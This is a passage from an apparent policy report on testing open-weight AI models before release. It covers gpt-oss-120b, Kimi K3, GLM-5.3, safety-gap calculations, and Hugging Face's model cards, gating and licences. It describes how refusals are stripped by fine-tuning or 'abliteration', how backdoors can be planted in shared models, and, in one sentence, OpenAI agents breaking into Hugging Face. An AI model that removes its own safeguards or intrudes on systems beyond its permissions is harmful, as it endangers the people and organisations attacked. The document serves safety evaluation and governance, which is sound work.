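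Testing a model before publishing it can prevent harm, but it delays publication and may lead the developer to hold back a safe model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, that publishing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, that publishing a safe one brings 10 units of benefit, and that the delay loses 1 unit. If the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, waiting for the result is worth 4 − 0.95 − 1, or about 2 units. If the test were no better than chance and flagged 10% of all models, waiting would be worth 0.5 − 0.95 − 1, or about −1.5 units, and the developer would do better to publish at once.

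The formula also assumes that an alarm would stop the release. If the developer would publish the model regardless of the result, even an excellent test doesn't affect the decision, and the delay helps only if defenders use the time. But the formula overstates the harm of false alarms, because a developer that wrongly holds back a safe model can test it again and publish it later.

A good result doesn't prove that a model is safe. In the example, passing the test lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 1.2%. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately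 resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible.

If tests stop being informative, waiting for more of them is much less useful, but that doesn't justify publishing. The developer has to decide using its current estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous. With the same invented values for harm and benefit, publishing does more good than harm only if that probability is below about 9%.

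### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

Many large AI companies have written policies for deciding whether to release a model, especially since the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Zhang describes these policies as sets of if-then commitments, under which a company must apply certain safeguards if a model's abilities cross a certain threshold. A company that hosts its model can, for example, limit access to customers whose identity it has checked, or keep the model from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its hacking ability. Once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer do either. Government bodies have recognised that restricting a release is one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for putting it into practice.

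OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss-120b came closest to following an if-then rule, with the "High" threshold as the condition. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and the modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, so the company argued that gpt-oss was also below High.

This argument depends on where the threshold is. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), o3 was close to the High threshold. It had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols, so that one test could have been decisive. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that the modified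 model scored below o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from the threshold.

OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Suggestions had to propose additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. The first results and transcripts METR received came from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, apparently because it considered the request for clear criteria only partly met.

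METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI didn't ask it to consider actors with more resources than the study's adversary, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes its own version. This is a serious omission, because anyone could download the start-up's version without paying for the training. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the study, and that its conclusions stayed the same.

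In *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the think tank CFG objects that OpenAI made the release decision by its own framework and "without external oversight". That is partly right. Outsiders reviewed the method and got OpenAI to improve the experiments, but they had no power over the release. CFG adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Critics can identify gaps in OpenAI's account because the company published so much of it.

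### Three releases in the summer of 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. The weights became public on 27 July, according to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*, an online list of models. The UK and US government institutes had published their joint test of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, which gave Moonshot four days to reconsider, but it kept to its planned date.

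During the hosted period, the institutes could still warn defenders about what was coming. But they could use the model only as Moonshot served it, so they presumably couldn't fine-tune it to see what an attacker might do with the weights.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights until about 28 August because of the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners would get access first, in controlled environments. The company also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate security testing, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

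Like the larger model, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was hosted before its weights were released, but Z.ai announced no safety delay for it. The model was first available as Ox Alpha, without naming its developer, on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies. The AI newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then identified the model and released its weights under the permissive MIT licence, while the larger model's weights were still on hold.

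Treating the two models differently may be reasonable if Flash is much worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, but the article gives no hacking scores for Flash. Flash has 320 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, so it needs less hardware and more people can use whatever ability it has. To justify the different treatment, Z.ai would need to show that Flash's hacking ability was below the level that had worried the company in GLM-5.3.

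| Model | Testing before the weights came out | Who did it | Delay | Result that would have stopped the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Biology and hacking, after adversarial fine-tuning | OpenAI and SecureBio, with outside reviewers of the method | No public hosted stage | A modified version reaching High, by unpublished thresholds |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking, through the hosted service | The UK and US institutes | 11 days | Not known |
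| GLM-5.3 | Hacking and safety controls | Z.ai and selected partners | About two weeks | Not known |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Not known | Not known | Anonymous hosted period, no announced safety delay | Not known |

Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights only when it had completed its safety evaluations and other preparations. A model can fail a completed evaluation, though, and Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the work was finished. It may have intended to extend the delay if the results were bad, but it published no condition for doing so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests could have changed the decision.

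### What GLM-5.3's two weeks achieved

The delay gave maintainers a little time to fix security flaws, and users a little time to install the fixes, before the weights came out and attackers could use GLM-5.3 to exploit them. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios reports that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them as high or critical. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model for their maintainers.

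But two weeks is a short time to fix hundreds of serious flaws and get the fixes to users, and the number of flaws found doesn't show how many were fixed. The delay also couldn't help with flaws found later. In October, long after GLM-5.3's delay had ended, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

The added safeguards probably discourage casual misuse, and they can keep working on Z.ai's own service. They offer much less protection against someone who downloads the weights and trains the refusals away. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release. Axios and eWeek mention safety evaluations and hardening, but neither reports whether Z.ai tried to undo its own safeguards by fine-tuning.

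The delay also came late, because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2 in June and made GLM-5.3 by training it further. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai had in effect carried out a worst-case evaluation of GLM-5.2 after releasing it:

G(B) ≥ 54.4 − 24.4 = 30 percentage points

Here G(B) is the safety gap of GLM-5.2, and B is what Z.ai spent on the extra training. The calculation assumes that Z.ai started from the same weights it had published. For this training, Z.ai built large numbers of simulated work environments, using AI agents to make some of them. Few outsiders could have done equivalent training, but anyone with similar resources could have started in June.

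According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws, but its score for exploiting them also more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. A developer that tests only for the skills it intended to teach could miss such a jump.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning could be correct even though he runs a competing company and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and they can keep that requirement indefinitely. Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 became largely ineffective once it published the weights.

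The newsletter suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench. Kimi K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the benchmark in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

### How rarely developers test for modification

Z.ai's delay and OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning were both unusual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes testing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning as "currently uncommon in practice", and adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously.

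In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, which the research organisation RAND published in May, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and compare them with how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

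Outsiders can usually count only the tests that a developer discloses, so some of these models may have had more testing than the review counted. However, an undisclosed test gives nobody outside the developer, including the people who downloaded the model, a reason to trust it. The period the review covered also ended before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it can't show whether practice improved in the summer of 2026.

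In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+. The grades cover much more than decisions about releasing weights, and the evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. Still, the grades suggest that the companies that can't intervene after release, and so most need to test beforehand, tend to test the least.

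### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues for developers whose open-weight models approach or match the best available in dangerous areas. It asks them to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model and what oversight exists there. A hosting company can apply the same settings to every customer, while published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or someone's bedroom.
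- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's.
- **Enabling capability** is what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do after fine-tuning, including abilities that the published version doesn't show.
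- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better computer security or checks by companies that make DNA to order.

The danger of a release depends on the environment, the threat sources and the model's capability. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society is resilient enough to absorb, so a release that was too dangerous one year might be acceptable the next if defences have improved.

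Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for an open-weight model should be lower than for a closed one. The controls on a hosted service reduce some of the risk, so an ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in a downloadable one.

The safety gap gives one way to calculate how much lower. Let L be the highest score on a test of dangerous ability that a developer is willing to make available to an attacker. A developer that tests only the published version of an open-weight model, whose score is S, should then require:

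S < L − G(B)

If the developer had set L at 50% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have passed as a closed model with its score of 24.4%. But with a safety gap of at least 30 points, the limit for the published weights would have been 20% or lower, so the model would have failed.

A developer that has already tested the modified model shouldn't also lower the threshold to allow for modification, since that would count its effect twice. It may still want a lower threshold because nobody can monitor how people use the weights. Tse and colleagues don't quantify either adjustment and instead recommend a holistic judgement. Two developers could therefore apply the framework conscientiously to the same model and disagree about whether to publish it.

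The judgement places each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after likely modifications | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for signs of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
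| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The yellow zone is hardest to apply to open models. A company can keep a closed model in the yellow zone indefinitely by checking who its customers are, filtering their requests and monitoring what they do. A staged release of an open-weight model usually ends when anyone can download it. The risk has to be low enough for the green zone by that last stage, or the earlier stages have only delayed the problem.

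Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, but they don't explain what changed during the two weeks to make full release acceptable. The added refusals would be a weak reason, because users could remove them. It would be a better reason if defenders had used the time to fix flaws, but outsiders would need to know which flaws and how many users had installed the fixes. If a developer later finds that a published model belongs in the red zone, the only responses Tse and colleagues can suggest are actions by the wider community.

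The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models at the same level need standardised tests, and models well below them need less. GLM-5.3 would be hard to place because, in Z.ai's tests, it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 by less than a point on CyberGym but trailed it by almost 24 points on ExploitBench. If developers could choose the benchmark, they could pick one that places their model in a category with less testing.

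Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the result because it publishes the kind of models that these rules would govern. Lower thresholds and mandatory worst-case tests would make Z.ai's own releases harder, which counts in the company's favor. But helping to write these recommendations doesn't commit Z.ai to following them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had no published safety framework.

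### Meta and Thinking Machines Lab

Meta has published a policy called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The Future of Life Institute credits the framework with more detail than before on identifying risks and working out how harm might occur. Its panel graded Meta's safety framework C−, compared with D− for Z.ai. The institute wants Meta to make its thresholds measurable, link them to levels of risk, and let auditors check whether the company follows them. It also lists Meta among four companies that have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to unacceptable danger. Such pledges give outsiders little assurance if a company can rewrite them when a model approaches the limit.

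Tse and colleagues cite the second version of Meta's framework as evidence that developers themselves recognise that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are immature. The immaturity of these methods makes the decision before release more important, and a vague threshold for that decision harder to defend.

In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an essay called *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Tse and colleagues draw on it for the case that open models help defenders, and for staged release, which lets developers and defenders monitor uptake at each step. Meta uses thresholds to decide whether a release is acceptable, while staging mainly determines how quickly to proceed. A developer needs a threshold because the stages would otherwise lead to full release whatever anyone finds along the way. It also needs stages so that it can see some real use before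 applying the threshold.

### Letting someone else judge

All these policies leave the developer to judge its own model. The developer knows the model better than anyone else, but it also wants the customers, reputation and influence that a release may bring. An internal safety group may not make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which received METR's recommendations on gpt-oss.

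One remedy is to make developers set their criteria before they see the results. METR would prefer companies to publish fixed risk thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, a company could update its thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. Zhang proposes that developers also specify the imagined attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Medical researchers already register their plans before a trial for a similar reason, since it is easy to find a favourable comparison afterwards.

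Advance commitments work only if somebody can check them. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to a model's weights and internal workings, starting before release. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues for extending the US government's voluntary review of new models to open-weight ones. A common objection is that this would be pointless because attackers will strip out the safeguards, leaving a different model from the one the government tested. The article replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too.

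A better approach is for reviewers to remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would cost more than testing the model as published, and a small developer may be unable to afford it. Reviewers could reserve this test for models near the frontier, but they would have to identify those models before developers released the weights, and a developer that gave no warning would avoid the review.

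## Hugging Face and the role of the hosting platform

Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish model weights, could in principle check a model before anyone downloads it, even if the developer did not notify reviewers in advance.

Most of what Hugging Face hosts is other people's work. A developer uploads a model to a page called a repository, usually with a model card, and visitors can download it. The site also hosts datasets and "Spaces", small applications that let people try a model in their browser. The company writes free software for loading and running models, including the widely used Transformers library, and rents out servers.

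More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to Nvidia, which announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2026) counted 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025. If the two counts are comparable, users have since added roughly 2,500 models a day.

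### Model cards in practice

Hugging Face gives developers a template for model cards, with one section for test results and another for "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". It encourages developers to fill in both, but they can leave out the card, in which case the model's page is blank.

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) measured how many developers use these sections. The study collected data on the 700,072 models on the site in June 2024, excluded those with restricted access, and kept the 456,545 that were ready to use. It then used a program written by Hugging Face's ethics team to detect whether a developer had filled in each section. Because some software automatically creates cards that say only "More information needed", the study screened out such placeholder text.

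Only 15.9% of the models had any information about evaluation, and 2.2% had any about risks. About one in a thousand had both, along with an estimate of carbon emissions from training.

These figures make the site look worse than it is for most users. Individuals, rather than companies or universities, had uploaded about 88% of the models, and only about 5% of all models were used in an application on the site. Many were probably experiments that nobody else relied on. A count weighted by downloads would be more useful, because a missing warning matters more on a model with a million users. On the other hand, the program checked only whether a section contained text, so a card could pass with one vague sentence about bias.

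The researchers also asked whether developers who test their models are more open about the risks. They used 7,092 models with published training data and a known size, and controlled for factors such as model age, popularity and type of developer. Models with test results had about 2.5 times the odds of having a risk section as models without them. This doesn't show that testing leads developers to document risks, since a conscientious developer is likely to do both.

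In an earlier internal Hugging Face study, cited by Chakraborti and colleagues, developers found the risk section the longest and hardest part of the card to complete, which may help explain the gaps. The official guidance divides the work among developers, managers and specialists in the social effects of technology, but most people who upload models work alone.

Hugging Face could require a completed card before it lists a model in search results. That would produce more cards, but many might be barely more informative than the placeholder text they replaced. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers and platforms go further, with measures that inform later users, set norms for them and bind them legally. It treats misuse detection and enforcement as necessary complements to these measures. A hospital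 can learn from a model card that a model makes errors in diagnosis, but the card does not stop anyone from deliberately misusing the model.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face has had more influence over which tests developers run. The first edition of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024, ranked language models by their average score on six public benchmarks. These covered school science, common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and the tendency to repeat popular falsehoods. None measured whether a model would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or how easily someone could remove its refusals.

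The leaderboard received 7,173 complete entries. It let people check developers' claims against a common set of tests, and volunteers flagged models that seemed to have been trained on the test questions. But developers could submit the same model repeatedly with small changes, which can raise its score without making it more useful.

Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 models from this leaderboard and found that the higher scorers were less likely to document risks. For each standard deviation by which a model's score rose, the odds that it had a risk section fell by 53.4%. This is a fall in the odds, which is slightly different from a fall in the probability. On average, 8.7% of these models had a risk section. For a model with that probability, the calculation is:

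odds before = 0.087 / 0.913 ≈ 0.095

odds after = 0.095 × (1 − 0.534) ≈ 0.044

probability after = 0.044 / 1.044 ≈ 4%

The researchers suggest that competing on performance alone can make developers less accountable. That is plausible, but 8.7% of 789 is about 69 models, which is few for an analysis with two dozen variables. The study also can't show what the same developers would have done without a leaderboard.

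In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the first edition of its Open LLM Leaderboard with a second that used harder tests, because the leading models' scores had bunched together and some models had probably been trained on the old questions. It retired the second edition in March 2025. By then, developers cared more about skills the tests didn't cover, and a ranking based on outdated tests could encourage them to improve the wrong things.

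In 2026 Hugging Face began collecting test results from the community instead. Developers and other users can add scores to a model's page, and each benchmark's page gathers the scores of different models. This spreads the work of testing, but a posted score is only as reliable as the test that produced it. The large differences between hosts running gpt-oss-120b show that an honest tester can easily get the wrong score. A safety score would be most useful if Hugging Face displayed the test settings beside it and marked whether anyone else had reproduced it. The platform could also display results for models with their safeguards removed, which developers have little reason to post themselves.

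### Access requests, content rules and malware scans

A developer can make a model "gated", so people must log in and share their contact details before downloading it. The developer can approve requests automatically or review each one. Meta has used gating to make people accept its licence for Llama models.

Gating gives the developer a list of who downloaded the model, and it may deter casual users. But approved users can share the files, as Solaiman warned, or upload a modified version without a gate. Automatic approval is weaker because it checks only what the person types in. Gating could do more during a staged release, when a developer gives the weights to a few partners it knows.

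Hugging Face has content rules and can restrict or remove models that break them. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism. People had already downloaded the model, and copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

Hugging Face doesn't take models down solely because their refusals have been removed. Developers openly label models on the site "uncensored" or "abliterated", the latter meaning that the weights were edited to remove refusals. Thousands of text models have been fine-tuned to disable safeguards, though Casper and colleagues give no exact count. A ban would also affect legitimate users such as safety researchers, who need these models for worst-case evaluations. Hugging Face itself needed a less restricted model during the July 2026 breach.

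The case for removal is much stronger when a model has little purpose except to cause harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Someone without technical skills might be unable to make such a model but can use a ready-made one. Removing it from a popular site therefore makes it harder for that person to get, even if copies exist elsewhere. To judge how well Hugging Face removes these models, outsiders would need to know how many models people report, how quickly staff remove them and how often someone uploads them again.

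Malware scanning deals with a different danger, that a downloaded file will harm the computer of the person who opens it. Some older file formats can contain instructions that run when a user loads the model. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and promotes safetensors, a format that stores the weights without instructions to run. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, only about 31% of usable models in June 2024 were correctly stored in safetensors or GGUF, the two formats whose details the site displays.

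Scanning is probably the platform's strongest direct protection, because a computer can check every file with little computation and most users want to avoid malware. But scanning doesn't show whether the model in a malware-free file will help someone attack a company, or whether an earlier developer trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular input. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people work on a model in turn, a single person can introduce such a fault.

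### Do restrictions survive when people modify a model?

Some licences forbid particular uses, including the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) family and Meta's Llama licence, which has an acceptable use policy. These terms are meant to apply to derivative models too, but the weights don't contain the licence, so whoever uploads a derivative has to restate the terms on its page.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens across Hugging Face. They used information on model pages to identify 1,033,781 links between models, each showing that one was made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or a similar method. They then used a program to detect licences that restrict harmful uses. In a sample of 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled, 96% of those the program flagged contained such restrictions, and it detected 91% of all the restricted ones.

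The researchers started with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. A fine-tuned version of Llama is one step from the original, and a compressed copy of that version is two. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell roughly as follows:

share after h more steps = current share × 2^(−h / 1.31)

In other words, the share halves every 1.31 steps, and three more steps leave only about a fifth of it.

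A missing restriction could mean that the uploader chose a more permissive licence or gave no licence information. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of models with enough public evidence to judge which terms apply. They defined the "governance horizon" as the number of steps at which this share falls below 20%. The share was 26% at six steps and 9% at seven, so the horizon was seven.

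The results are weaker than a horizon of seven steps suggests. After one step, only 38% of models had enough evidence, so someone checking a direct descendant of a restricted model would usually fail to establish its terms. The share rose above half at some points between steps two and four, then fell again.

The researchers' definitions account for part of the decline. The researchers count a model as ambiguous if any of its ancestors lacks licence information, even when its own licence is clear, so models with more ancestors are more likely to be counted as ambiguous. They also appear to treat a licence as unknown if it isn't on their list of permissive licences and doesn't restrict harmful uses. A licence that clearly bans commercial use, for example, might count as unknown. These choices probably make the problem look somewhat larger than it is, although many model pages do lack a usable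 licence.

Merging can weaken restrictions in another way. When all the models in a merger had restrictive licences, 4.5% of the resulting models had a permissive licence, compared with 6.6% when the merger mixed restrictive and permissive licences. The difference is small, and the two groups also differed in age, which could explain some of it.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a site where programmers share Python software. They scored how restrictive each package's licence was, starting with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people to share modified versions on the same terms. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 after two steps, then levelled off. They conclude that the steeper decline on Hugging Face comes from how people reuse models, since software packages list the packages they depend on in a form that computers can read. That explanation is reasonable,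 but the comparison is loose because the GPL governs how people share software rather than what they use it for, and the researchers measured the two sites differently.

### What better licence records could achieve

Hugging Face could fill in some of the missing licence information itself. Xu and colleagues simulated three possible rules, two of which would make a model without licence information inherit terms from its ancestors. Applying either of these two rules to fewer than half of the affected models didn't change the horizon. At 75%, the horizon ranged from seven steps to more than 30, depending on which models the platform fixed. Neither rule would help the many chains that contain no usable licence.

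The third rule would require every model to have a declared licence position, and would treat a model as restricted if its ancestors had none. Applying the rule to half of the affected models moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps, and applying it to three quarters moved it to 19.8. But part of the gain comes from assigning restrictions that developers may never have intended, so the records would be more complete but not necessarily more accurate.

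Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the record with the model, for example through a cryptographic signature, a licence record stored with the weights, or a register of derivatives kept by the platform. This could help an honest business find out which terms apply, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin could remove the record or upload the weights under a new name. Casper and colleagues treat tracing a model's origins from the model itself as an unsolved technical problem.

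The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss-120b and the MIT licence on GLM-5.3-Flash don't forbid harmful uses, so even a perfect record can't pass such restrictions on to models derived from them. Where restrictions do exist, a missing notice doesn't cancel them in law, but it makes them harder to discover and enforce.

### Is the platform a natural point of control?

Hugging Face can use one website to reach millions of developers whom a government would otherwise have to deal with separately. It can show warnings where people download models, remove models from search results, and pause downloads while someone tests a model. These abilities are good reasons to involve the platform in safety, but they give much less reason to expect it to keep dangerous models out of circulation.

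Testing every model would cost too much. At GLM-5.2's price of about $46 a run, putting 3 million models through the UK AI Security Institute's ten-run network test would cost:

3,000,000 × 10 × $46 ≈ $1.4 billion

This cost is for a single hacking test, without attempting to modify the models. Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?* gives an estimate of $150 million for Hugging Face's annual revenue, so the test would cost more than nine times that amount.

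That calculation greatly overstates what a sensible programme would cost. Many of the models are small, specialised or unable to write text at all. More importantly, a good worst-case evaluation of an original model covers every derivative that costs less to make than the budget the evaluation assumes. The restricted originals in Xu and colleagues' study had almost 70 known descendants each, so testing the originals would avoid much repeated testing.

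Hugging Face could therefore concentrate on new models that approach the best available ones, and withhold them until a qualified tester had finished testing them. Each test would be expensive, but few would be needed. Hugging Face would also have to re-examine popular derivatives when somebody found a cheaper or better way to modify a model.

A developer that disliked this rule could publish elsewhere. Chinese developers already use Alibaba's ModelScope, which offers a similar service in China, where people can't normally reach Hugging Face without a mirror, a site that copies its files. Any developer can also put weights on its own website or share them through a peer-to-peer network. A rule applied by Hugging Face alone would delay the next model from Z.ai or Moonshot only if the company agreed to wait.

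*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to uranium centrifuges. It recommends placing controls on the chips that run the models and making commercial distributors bear a proportionate share of legal responsibility for foreseeable harm.

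People may find a removed model elsewhere. This is a strong objection to relying on a platform to stop a state or a skilled criminal group, but a weaker one for harms that depend on easy access. If Hugging Face removes a model made to produce sexual images of a real person, some people will find another copy, but others won't know where to look or will give up. A removal can therefore be useful even if copies survive, depending on how many people it deters.

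### Hugging Face's policy positions and work with ROOST

Hugging Face has a direct interest in how governments treat open models, because it depends on people publishing them. In July 2023 it joined GitHub, Creative Commons and others in a paper on the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation. The group asked lawmakers to clarify that sharing open-source AI components in a public repository wouldn't by itself bring a developer under the Act's requirements, and to keep the rules for general-purpose models proportionate. In 2024 Hugging Face also defended wide access to weights in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy.

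Its position was much the same in July 2026. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Hugging Face was one of 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, that signed a letter asking the US government not to unduly limit open-weight models. The signatories argued that such models widen access, encourage competition and give businesses more control. These benefits are real, but they don't determine what a developer should test before publishing a model that is unusually good at hacking.

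Hugging Face also supports the development of shared safety tools. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit launched in February 2025 to provide free software for detecting and reviewing harmful content. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the user writes. OpenAI published the models on Hugging Face in October 2025, and ROOST set up a community where users of such models can compare experiences.

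A small company can inspect such a filter and adapt the policy to its own users. But like Mistral's Shieldstral, these tools help only organisations that choose to use them.

### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia, whose chips train and run most leading AI models, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Clubic's estimate of the platform's annual revenue. Nvidia had been a minority shareholder since 2023. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had approached Nvidia because the platform needed more computing power, support and visibility, according to The Next Web (2026). He and the other founders plan to stay.

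According to Fortune (2026), the platform is worth so much to Nvidia because businesses that run open-weight models need chips, and Nvidia expects these models to become a core source of revenue. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been major Nvidia customers but are developing their own chips. Delangue wants Hugging Face to grow from 18 million users to 100 million "in the next few years".

Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model developer, chip maker and cloud provider, and that users wouldn't need Nvidia hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) still raises the question of whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. Nvidia could do so without breaking those promises, for instance by making its chips the default or ranking its models higher in search results.

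The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. The questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden. The department routinely asks companies about proposed mergers and may take no action.

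Nvidia had not completed the purchase by mid-November and expected to close it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had announced the deal and championed open models, resigned that month. Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief* reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over while the board looked for a successor. Delangue said that Hugging Face would "keep fighting for open-source AI", but the company gave Mint no further details about the deal's status. A new chief executive might value open models less than Huang did.

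If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, the site's owner will also be its largest contributor of models and datasets, with more than 500 models of its own. Nvidia would then control the pages where users compare its models with its competitors'. An independent body could test the models, or at least publish the rules for displaying the results, so that users wouldn't have to rely on Nvidia's promise of neutrality.

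Nvidia could easily afford more safety testing. Running the institute's network test on every model would cost $1.4 billion, about 1.2% of the $115.84 billion in revenue Nvidia reported in November for a single quarter. In its announcement, Nvidia said it could help Hugging Face improve safety and model evaluation, but it didn't commit to testing models before users can download them. It would have a commercial reason to avoid requiring such tests, because it sells more chips when more people run open models.

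## How laws and government testing treat open models

Governments could require tests that hosting platforms have little reason to insist on. The European Union does this for the most advanced models, open or closed. The US government's testing programme is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. China's binding rules deal mainly with AI services offered to the public.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

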